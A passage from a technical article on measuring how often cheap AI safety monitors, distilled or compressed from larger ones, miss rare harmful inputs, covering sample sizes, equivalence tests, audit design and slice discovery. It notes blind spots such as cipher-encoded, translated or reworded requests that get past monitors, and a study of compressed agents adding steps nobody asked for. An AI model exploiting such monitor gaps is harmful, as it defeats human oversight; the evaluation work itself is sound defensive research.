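3. MCMC computes the posterior in full, starting from the network's samples to save time. The workflow accepts the result if the many parallel chains of samples agree with one another.

The largest test involved estimating six parameters of decision-making for each of 15,000 people, using data from an online task that measured how quickly they sorted words and pictures.

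| Step | Data sets entering | Accepted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 15,000 | 13,498 | 86, of which 85 for training and its checks |
| Reweighting | 1,502 | 827 | 47 |
| MCMC | 675 | 554 | 526 |

The whole run took 659 minutes, compared with an estimated 11,594 for MCMC on every data set. The 4.5% of data sets that reached the last step took up about 80% of the 659 minutes. None of the three steps gave an acceptable answer for 121 people, but the statistician knows which ones and can run MCMC for longer or reconsider the model.

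The weak point is the first step, which accepted 90% of the data sets without measuring accuracy. It tests only whether the input is unusual. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean a better posterior. The first step can also flag data sets that the network handles well. In another of their tests, the 10,000 data sets came from the same source as the training simulations, and the first step still sent 481 of them on, about the 5% that the cut-off implies. The network's answers for these data sets were mostly fine.

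Wrongly accepted answers are harder to detect, because a wrong answer is accepted if its data set looks ordinary. Li and colleagues compared accepted answers with long MCMC runs and found that most were good, though less accurate than those from the later steps. They checked at most 100 accepted data sets in each problem. If 1% of the 13,498 accepted answers were badly wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

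Where accuracy matters most, Li and colleagues suggest sending every data set through the second step. At the speed in the table, reweighting all 15,000 would take just under eight hours. Some of the data sets that the first step accepted would fail the k̂ test and need MCMC, but the whole process would still take far less time than running MCMC on every data set, unless a large share of them failed.

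### What carries over to safety tools

Checking an approximate posterior can be much easier than computing the exact one. Prior times likelihood gives the height of the true posterior at any point, up to a constant, so a statistician can compare the approximation with the truth without running MCMC. There is no such formula for whether a prompt is harmful. A developer can check a verdict only against the full tool or human labels, so each check takes as much work as getting the verdict from them directly.

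When a distilled monitor and its teacher both output probabilities, the developer can compute the KL divergence between their outputs for each prompt and look at the distribution instead of the mean. Huggins and colleagues argue for choosing a measure that bounds the error of interest, but only their reasoning carries over to monitors. For a monitor, that error is usually the miss rate in each important slice at the threshold the developer will use, and a small average divergence does not bound it.

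The ratio of the teacher's probability of harm to the student's is roughly equivalent to an importance weight. If the teacher gives 0.9 and the student 0.001, the ratio is 900. Sorting the test prompts by this ratio puts the student's most serious departures from the teacher at the top of the list for review. Harmful prompts that both models miss won't appear there. The k̂ statistic and its 0.7 threshold do not carry over, because they describe how quickly a weighted average becomes reliable, and a developer can't reweight a verdict that has already let a prompt through. The monitor in use is the raw approximation, without reweighting, which is the case where Huggins and colleagues found k̂ misleading.

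Simulation-based calibration needs a simulator that produces inputs with known answers. For a monitor, the nearest substitute is a language model that writes prompts to order, but it is not a very close one. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for instance, did much better on generated conversations than on real ones. The logic is easier to borrow. Before trusting a check, developers can try it on a monitor they know is useless. In the invented 10,000-input example near the start, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with the first monitor on 98.2% of inputs, while the second monitor, which catches 80% of harmful inputs, agrees on only 97.6%. A developer who tried this would see that overall fidelity is the wrong test.

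The local classifier test transfers well to safety tools because it needs only examples from two sources. A developer can train a classifier to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the shortcut and the full tool will disagree. If disagreements were spread at random, no classifier could beat guessing on new prompts. If one does, disagreements are concentrated in certain kinds of prompts, which an overall disagreement rate would not reveal. The prompts with the highest predicted disagreement show which kinds. Failure to beat guessing is weaker evidence that disagreements are spread at random, since the classifier may have had too few examples of a rare kind of prompt to learn from.

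Developers of safety monitors can also use Cabezas and colleagues' method of setting separate cut-offs. If a developer has 19 harmful prompts from one slice, they can set the monitor's threshold for that slice at the lowest of those prompts' scores. A new harmful prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring lowest and getting through. Reducing that chance to 1% requires 99 prompts. These percentages are averages over possible sets of calibration prompts, so an unlucky set can let more through. The method also requires recognising which slice each new prompt belongs to. It may raise many false alarms, and it offers no guarantee against attackers who change what they send.

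A developer can easily copy the workflow's first step by measuring how far the internal states a prompt produces are from those produced by the training data. This check would catch strange inputs but miss harmful requests in ordinary language. Falling back on the full tool, as a cascade of monitors does, is less safe than falling back on MCMC. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that a neural network can give the wrong posterior on data unlike the simulations, while converged MCMC still gives the right posterior for the assumed model. A large monitor is also a neural network and may fail on the same strange inputs as the small one. For example, Llama-Guard-3 and its distilled student both did badly on requests written in character codes.

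The whole arrangement transfers best to semantic entropy probes, because a developer can run the full calculation for any single question. If a check for unusual inputs sends 10% of questions to the full procedure, which requires ten extra answers each, the model generates an average of two answers per question, including the original, instead of 11. The developer can also run the full procedure on a random sample of the questions that pass the check, to measure how often the probe is wrong on inputs that look ordinary.

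## How many rare cases must be tested, and how should they be sampled?

Suppose a shortcut misses a fraction p of the harmful inputs in some slice, and a developer tests it on n of them, drawn independently. The chance that it catches all n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is at most 5%, a developer who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

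Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 harmful cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simpler calculation for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, where n is above 30, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

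The developer needs that many cases in every slice they want to make a claim about. Catching all 50 cipher requests in the earlier example would show only that the miss rate in that slice is below 5.8%. AIR-Bench 2024 has about 18 prompts per risk category, so a perfect score in one category is still consistent with a failure rate of 15%. Putting 299 prompts in each of its 314 categories would take 93,886 prompts instead of the current 5,694.

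A model that shows no failures in one slice may still fail in another. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 75 harmful English prompts and machine translations of them into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The English result alone would put the failure rate below 3.9%. A small version of Llama Guard labelled the answers, and Gaikwad didn't check its error rate, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

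### Allowing for a few misses

The 299-case test is hard to pass. A shortcut with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 cases without a miss. A developer can allow some misses by testing more cases. Passing the test in any row below gives the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%.

| Misses allowed | Cases per slice | Chance of passing one slice | Chance of passing all 20 slices |
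|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 85% |

The last two columns are for a shortcut that misses 0.1% of harmful inputs in every slice, which is one-tenth of the limit. A developer who tests 20 slices and allows no misses would almost certainly reject this shortcut.

Testing many slices usually calls for a stricter standard in each, but not if the developer approves the shortcut only when it passes in every slice. A shortcut that misses too many cases in one slice would still have to pass there to be approved, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are. The stricter standard is needed when the developer deploys the shortcut only in the slices where it passed. If the true miss rate is 1% in each of 20 slices, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Keeping that chance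 below 5% requires 99.75% confidence in each slice, or 597 cases per slice without a miss.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur studies how often models give harmful answers, but the same calculation works for a monitor's miss rate. It compares two hypotheses: a risky system that fails at rate p, and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate r · p. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the system is the risky one are multiplied by

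Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r · p)]ⁿ

Take r = 0.5 and n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If p is 1%, Λ is 0.07, so a clean result would lower the probability of the risky hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability would fall only to about 44%. In that case, both systems would probably have produced a clean result, so the developer learns little from seeing one.

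To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the developer needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / (p · (1 − r))

Kaur derives τ from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, τ is 0.01. The test then needs 915 trials when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The zero-failure rule is the special case where τ is 0.05 and the acceptable system never fails (r = 0), so it needs fewer trials.

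The formula also limits what testing can show. If the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds when p is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. For a monitor tested on harmful prompts, p is the share of those prompts that it misses. That share is often several per cent, so a few hundred prompts per slice can be strong evidence. The limit matters much more for tests on live traffic, where almost every input is harmless.

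Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when p, the risky system's failure rate, is above 0.13%. At 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. The risky system should then fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the tested system is the safer one. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the system only when p is below about 0.27%.

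All these counts assume independent trials, and benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 299 prompts is then worth about 88 independent ones, and matching 299 independent prompts would take about 1,017. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final bound.

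The developer also has to decide what counts as a trial. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses. If an attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

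### Is the shortcut as good as the full tool?

Many full tools would fail a test for a 1% miss rate. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks in Kramár and colleagues' experiments. A developer replacing such a tool needs to show that the shortcut isn't much worse. Suppose they run both on the same 50 harmful prompts from one slice.

| | Shortcut catches | Shortcut misses |
|---|---|---|
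| Full tool catches | 44 | 4 |
| Full tool misses | 1 | 1 |

Recall is 96% for the full tool and 90% for the shortcut. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the five prompts where the tools disagree and gives p = 0.38. The developer might report "no significant difference" even though the shortcut could easily be ten points worse, since a 90% confidence interval for the loss of recall runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points.

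Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can occur either because there is no difference that matters or because the sample is too small to detect one that does. An equivalence test can distinguish between these explanations. The developer states a margin in advance, assumes that the difference is at least that large, and claims equivalence only if the data reject this assumption in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

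The developer usually needs to test only whether the shortcut catches less than the full tool, since catching more is no problem. This is a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes one for comparing a cheaper model with a reference model on the same data, including clustered data.

The number of prompts depends on the margin m and on the share d of prompts where the tools disagree. Singh gives the formula

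n ≈ 6.18 · d / m²

If the tools disagree on 10% of a slice, as in the table, a margin of two points requires about 1,550 prompts and a margin of five points requires about 250. If the tools are equally good, these sample sizes give the developer an 80% chance of showing it. Singh presents the formula as a requirement for the two-sided test, but that test would succeed only about 60% of the time with this many prompts. Reaching 80% in both directions requires replacing 6.18 in the formula with 8.56.

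Running both tools on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. Singh calculates that a typical comparison of a compressed model with its original, at a two-point margin, needs 1,855 items if both models get the same items and 7,722 if each model gets its own sample.

Few people run these tests. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In the public item-by-item results Singh collected, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were too small to show either equivalence within two points or a detectable difference.

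The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, so it should differ between slices. A developer might accept five more missed spam requests in 100 but not five more missed requests for help with nerve agents. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), for example, uses a margin of three points because the smallest gain from moving up one model size was 5.2 points, from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. With 542 tasks and a correction for testing four model sizes, the 4-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model passed clearly. The 4-bit versions of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed, both with an adjusted p of 0.051.

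A shortcut can pass an equivalence test on the slice even if it misses prompts that the full tool catches, because it may catch others that the full tool misses. The developer should therefore also report the prompts that only the full tool catches. The table shows four, or 8%, but with only 50 prompts the true share could be as high as 17%.

### Misses that nobody checks

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which inputs are harmful. On live traffic, the developer knows this only for inputs that someone has checked, and reviewers normally check what the monitor flags.

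Doctors have the same problem, which they call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few patients with a normal scan do.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
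| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients and applies it to all patients with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among those with normal scans (400 × 5/40). By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

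The corrected figure depends heavily on the few known misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after correction. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%. The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. User complaints and press reports about a monitor's misses violate this assumption, because people report only the misses they notice.

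If reviewers check only flagged inputs, the bottom row of the table is empty. The monitor caught every harmful input they know about, so its measured recall is 100% however many it missed, and they can't correct the estimate. A cascade creates the same problem when the full tool receives only what the shortcut passes on. This is an easy mistake to make. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised.

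Reviewed cases can also make a problem look more common than it is. *proxymate* (2026) describes a messaging platform where experts reviewed cases drawn mostly from a queue of suspicious content and found scams in 31.9% of them. Reweighting the cases to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%, but this figure is still uncertain because the cases covered too narrow a range for any weighting to make them fully representative. A developer can avoid this bias by randomly sampling cleared traffic from the start.

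### Auditing 10 million requests

Suppose a shortcut screens 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. It clears 9.9 million requests, including all 100 dangerous ones. The developer audits a random 0.1% of the cleared requests by running the full tool on them and having people check what it flags.

The audit covers 9,900 requests and would find 0.1 dangerous ones on average, so there is a 90% chance that it finds none. By the 3/n rule, finding none shows only that fewer than about 0.03% of cleared requests are dangerous, which could still be 3,000 a day. If the developer repeats the audit every day, it takes 30 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then 3,000 dangerous requests have got through. To have a 95% chance in a single day, the developer would need to audit about 292,000 requests.

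Dangerous requests make up about one in 99,000 of the cleared traffic, which is below the limit that Kaur calculates for a benchmark of 100,000 prompts, but larger audits are possible. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels over a million items a day. False alarms then become the main difficulty. If the full tool wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, an audit of 292,000 requests produces 292 false alarms and about three dangerous requests, so people have to check nearly 300 flags.

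The developer can find more wrongly cleared requests with the same 9,900 checks by using the shortcut's scores to choose which requests to check. They could use half the checks on the 1% of cleared requests with the highest scores, which came closest to being flagged, and the other half on the rest.

| Cleared requests | Number | Audited | Chance of being audited | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5% | 20 |
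| The rest | 9,801,000 | 4,950 | 0.05% | 1,980 |

The weight is one divided by the chance of being audited. Each dangerous request the audit finds among the high scorers therefore stands for 20 such requests. Adding up the weights of the dangerous requests found gives an estimate of their total number, and this estimate is correct on average. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar design, the estimate is valid even if the scores are inaccurate, because the developer samples at random within each group.

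Suppose 80 of the 100 dangerous requests are among the high scorers. The audit then finds four of them on average, 40 times as many as before, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. It still finds one of the other 20 only about every 99 days, and on that day the estimate jumps by 1,980.

But if the shortcut gave all 100 dangerous requests confidently low scores, the audit would find only 0.05 of them on average, half as many as a plain random audit. A shortcut that can't decode a cipher may well score it like harmless text. The loss is no greater than half because half of the checks still went to low scorers. If the developer audited only high scorers, they would never find these requests, and weighting the results could not correct for the omission because the requests had no chance of being selected.

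Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (score + ε)

where the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. In production this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. They also tested it in simulations. Raising the score to the fourth power, to favour suspicious items more strongly, made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items then carried enormous weights. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%. The simulated violations mostly had high scores to begin with, so this says little about misses with confidently low ones.

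A developer can reduce this risk by using a different signal to choose what to audit, such as the score of an unrelated monitor or a classifier trained to predict where the shortcut and the full tool disagree. The two signals may still share blind spots, as most pairs of monitors in Karne's study did. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) presents a method for problems where as few as one item in a million is of interest, which updates each item's chance of selection as labels come in. This method should help once an audit has found a few misses of a particular kind, but until then it relies on the initial scores alone.

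### Scoring the worst part instead of the whole

A developer with good samples from every slice can use the highest error rate in any slice, called the worst-slice error, instead of the average. Measuring 20 slices takes 20 times as many cases as measuring one equally well. The measured worst-slice error also tends to be too high, because the highest of 20 noisy estimates has usually been raised by chance. If the true miss rate is 5% in every slice and the developer tests 100 cases in each, the highest measured rate will typically be about 9%. The developer should retest the slice with the highest rate on new cases before concluding that something is wrong with it.

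Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst-off share α of inputs, doesn't require a list of slices, because no slice at least that large can have a higher average loss. The formula is

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) · average of max(L − η, 0) ]

where L is the loss on an input and η is a cut-off, so that only losses above η contribute to the second term.

With yes/no errors, CVaR is the earlier bound, the error rate divided by α, so it adds no information beyond the average. It becomes useful when losses vary in size. For example, if the KL divergence between a teacher's and a student's verdicts is 4.5 on 100 of 10,000 prompts and 0.01 on the rest, the average is 0.055, which looks harmless, but CVaR is 0.91 for the worst 5% and 4.5 for the worst 1%.

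CVaR also needs a large sample, because only a share α of the test inputs falls in the tail. To have 1,000 inputs in the worst 1%, a developer has to test 100,000. CVaR gives no guarantee for a slice smaller than α. In the 10-million-request example, α would have to be 0.001% to cover the dangerous requests, so the developer should calculate CVaR over harmful test prompts instead of live traffic.

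Unchecked inputs are a problem for CVaR too. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of the cases have been checked, and half of those are positive. One predictor always answers "negative" and another always answers "positive", so each is wrong on half of the checked cases. If all the unchecked cases are negative, CVaR for the worst half is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. If they are all positive, the two values swap. Collecting more data in the same way would never show which predictor is better.

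Mansouri solves this by assuming a limit on how far the odds of a positive outcome can differ between checked and unchecked cases that look alike. This gives a range of possible CVaRs, and the developer then checks the cases that narrow the range most for their cost. In an experiment with loan records, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed 61% of the uncertainty, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

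For a monitor, this ordering has the same weakness as sampling by score. If the assumed limit is a factor of two, a case with an estimated 50% chance of being harmful could have a true chance between 33% and 67%, so it is worth checking. For a case with an estimated chance of 0.1%, the range is only 0.05% to 0.2%. A dangerous request in an unfamiliar cipher could easily get an estimate that low, and the developer would check it last.

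## How can the rare failures be found?

In the 10-million-request example, a random audit must run for a month to have a good chance of finding a single dangerous request. A developer who wants examples sooner has to search where failures are more likely, or write the inputs themselves. Most of these methods can't give a failure rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample. But after finding one miss, the developer can collect more inputs of the same kind and test them as a slice.

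### Searching for disagreements

A developer can sort inputs by how much the cheap tool's score differs from the original's, then have people read those with the largest differences. The sorting needs no labels, so the pool of inputs can be much larger than any test set. Hooker and colleagues found their pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs) through the same kind of comparison. The pool doesn't have to resemble real traffic, so it can include old attacks, forum posts and text in unusual languages.

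Suppose a pool of a million inputs contains ten dangerous requests that the full tool flags but the shortcut clears, and the tools disagree on 1% of the pool. A developer who read 10,000 random inputs would find 0.1 of the ten on average, while one who read the 10,000 disagreements would find all ten, and could start with the inputs that only the full tool flags. Finding the disagreements requires a million runs of the full tool. That may be acceptable for a monitor, since the developer does it once and offline, but semantic entropy would require about ten million extra answers.

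With a labelled pool, the developer can also see which tool was right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes measuring "correctness agreement" for quantized language models. This is the overlap between the questions the original model answers correctly and those the quantized model answers correctly.

If the pool doesn't contain the inputs that cause trouble, the developer can generate them. Software engineers call this differential testing: they give the same input to two programs that should behave alike and look for different outputs. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built a tool called DFLARE that does this for compressed image classifiers. It starts from an image on which both models agree and repeats these steps:

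1. Alter the image slightly, for example by adding noise or blurring it.
2. If the two models now give different labels, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the altered image if its fitness is at least as high as that of the best image so far.

The fitness of an image is

|p_original − p_compressed| / 0.001 + novelty

where each p is the probability that a model gives to its top label. Novelty is 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any that the search has produced before, and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the search towards images on which the models are close to disagreeing, and the second stops it from going round in circles. Without the novelty term, the search succeeded for only 83% of starting images on average.

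Tian and colleagues tested the full method on 21 pairs of models, using 500 starting images for each pair. It found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 attempts on average. An earlier tool needed about 3,640 attempts and succeeded for 12% to 21% of images on ImageNet. For three of these pairs, the models had disagreed on at most 0.62% of images in the ordinary test sets.

A 100% success rate is little help in judging whether a particular compressed model is bad, since every pair had disagreements close to every image. The number of attempts the search needed is more informative. Tian and colleagues made 13 versions of one classifier by pruning a different layer each time. All 13 were within 0.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, but the search needed far more attempts when the pruned layer was near the end of the network. A developer could use the number of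 attempts to choose between compressed versions with equal average scores, although it measures how easily these particular image alterations cause a disagreement, not how much harm the disagreement would do.

Neither kind of search can find an error that both tools make, because the searches look only for differences between the tools. One of Tian and colleagues' side experiments suggests that such searches can miss many errors. They used two standard attacks to create images meant to fool a single compressed model. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 such images made the compressed model and its original disagree. Those attacks usually work, so both models probably gave the same wrong label on most of the images. Adding an unrelated monitor to the comparison would reveal some shared errors, but probably not all.

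Differential testing is also harder with text than with images. A slightly blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, but changing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one or into nonsense. Someone therefore has to read each generated input before counting it as a failure.

### Grouping errors into slices

A list of individual misses doesn't show what they have in common. Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, without anyone having to name the groups first.

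The idea owes much to medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly described patients already under treatment.

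Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately. To test whether a computer could find the groups, they sorted the test images into two to five clusters by the similarity of the network's internal representations, then compared the clusters' error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. Anyone looking at the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

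The same method failed on X-rays of limbs. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, and clustering did little to separate cases of that disease, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Clustering can only separate groups that the network represents differently, and a network may do badly on a group because it doesn't represent the relevant features.

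Later methods use a second model's representation. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses models trained on inputs and text together, such as images with captions. It groups inputs with similar content on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, then picks a phrase to describe each group. The researchers tested it on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak slice, and it found the slice in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The rare slices in these tests made up 1% to 10% of their class, so even the 36% was measured on slices much more common than the dangerous inputs in live traffic.

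A slice that looks like a weakness may also turn out not to be one. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of images to 15 people with some training in machine learning and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then collected other images matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

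| Images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Slices from Domino | 73% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot, another method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select errors. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests in every language, an algorithm could still group 20 missed French requests into a slice. As with a worst-slice error, the developer should retest on new French requests before concluding that French is a problem.

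The way the algorithm forms its groups can also exaggerate a failure. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Domino to real medical images. In chest X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Sorting patients by age, sex and other recorded attributes had not revealed such weak groups. In photographs of skin, it found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions with only 5% accuracy. At least 97% of the errors in that group must be false alarms, because so few of the lesions were malignant. The method groups images partly by the classifier's own predictions, so it may have gathered many of the false alarms into one group.

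Another approach starts by guessing which conditions cause errors, instead of starting from clusters. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest conditions that might confuse an object detector, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A second model scored how well each object fitted each condition, and the method kept the conditions where errors rose with the score. On a benchmark of slices that experts had defined from real errors, 73% of the method's top ten matches belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. But the researchers had corrected every prediction outside the defined slices, which makes the slices easier to find than they would be among scattered errors.

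A developer could do the same for a monitor, since language models are good at suggesting and recognising types of request. Experiments on text are still small. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program chose online comments for an annotator, who said whether each belonged to a given group. After a few hundred answers, the program could recognise comments about women or Christians. Nearly 1,000 answers did little to improve its recognition of comments that readers had marked as "sad". The researchers suggest that groups with similar wording are easier to identify. If so, dangerous requests that share an aim but few words would be harder to find this way.

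For a shortcut, the developer can group the cases where it disagrees with the full tool instead of grouping its errors, which needs no labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025) similarly compares two language models to find kinds of text that one predicts better than the other. The difference in the models' average scores did not indicate how many such kinds there were.

It is hard to know how many slices any of these methods miss on real data. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that error slices have no ground truth and that researchers have no standard way to evaluate the methods. The methods also need enough errors to form a group. A slice that makes up 0.1% of 5,000 harmful prompts has only five members, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images.

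### Constructed cases

To test for failures that have never appeared in the data, a developer can have experts write harmful requests and record the correct verdict for each before either tool processes it. Because these verdicts don't come from the full tool, the test can expose errors that both tools make. The developer can also plant the requests in live traffic, where they pass through the same cascade, thresholds and reviewers as other traffic.

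*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes a purpose-built test that caught failures general tests missed. The paper studies compressed language models that act as agents and follow written operating procedures, and the test counts steps the model adds that no instruction mentions. Some compressed models passed the usual checks on text prediction, accuracy and closeness to the original, yet clearly failed this test. The arrangement of the compression errors mattered more than their size. Among models that predicted text equally well, errors that pushed the model in a consistent direction caused invented steps, while the more scattered errors from pruning did not. A screen for consistent errors that takes little compute correctly predicted the result for all six compressed models with known outcomes, which is promising, but the sample is small.

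The developer can use transformations to turn one test case into many. They take a clearly harmful request and reword it, translate it or place it in a longer document, without changing what it asks for. The tool's verdict should stay the same, as it should when Awal and colleagues rename the variables in a program. If the verdict changes, the tool is wrong about at least one version.

This test compares a tool's results on different versions of the same request, so it also catches some errors that both tools make. Suppose both tools flag a request in English but miss its translation. A disagreement search finds nothing, but the transformation test finds a failure in each tool. The test can't find a request that a tool misses in every version. The developer should transform harmless requests too, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything in an unusual format would look excellent.

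Even plain rewording can make a rare failure common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several other models were to give a harmful answer to each version. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most effective paraphrase raised it from 0.02% to 45%. These figures are for models that answer requests, but they are a good reason to test monitors on more than one wording too.

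Artificial cases can be easier than real ones, and Alfano and colleagues' probe did find generated conversations easier. Bissoto and colleagues planted hospital tags and bright lines in X-rays to create groups with known weaknesses, and their method found the groups. They acknowledge that the causes of failure in real images may be subtler. A harmful request may also stop being harmful when a machine translates it poorly, and a language model that writes hundreds of test requests may give them a shared style that the monitor detects.

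A developer can check whether constructed requests resemble real ones of the same kind by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the constructed requests differ from real ones in some consistent way, and the monitor may be relying on that difference. This check needs real examples, which the developer may not have for the most dangerous categories. Also, the people who wrote the requests chose the mix of cases, so a monitor that misses 10% of them doesn't necessarily miss 10% of harmful requests in traffic.

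### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most predictable answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times.

Measuring such small probabilities directly takes a huge number of answers. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a developer who samples 500 answers has only a 5% chance of getting even one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then corrected for the modification with importance weights, the same ratios that statisticians use to check approximate posteriors:

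estimate = average, over answers y from the copy, of [ p_original(y) / p_copy(y) ] · harmful(y)

Here harmful(y) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, so about 100 of 500 answers are harmful. If each of these is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, each has a weight of 0.0005, and the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

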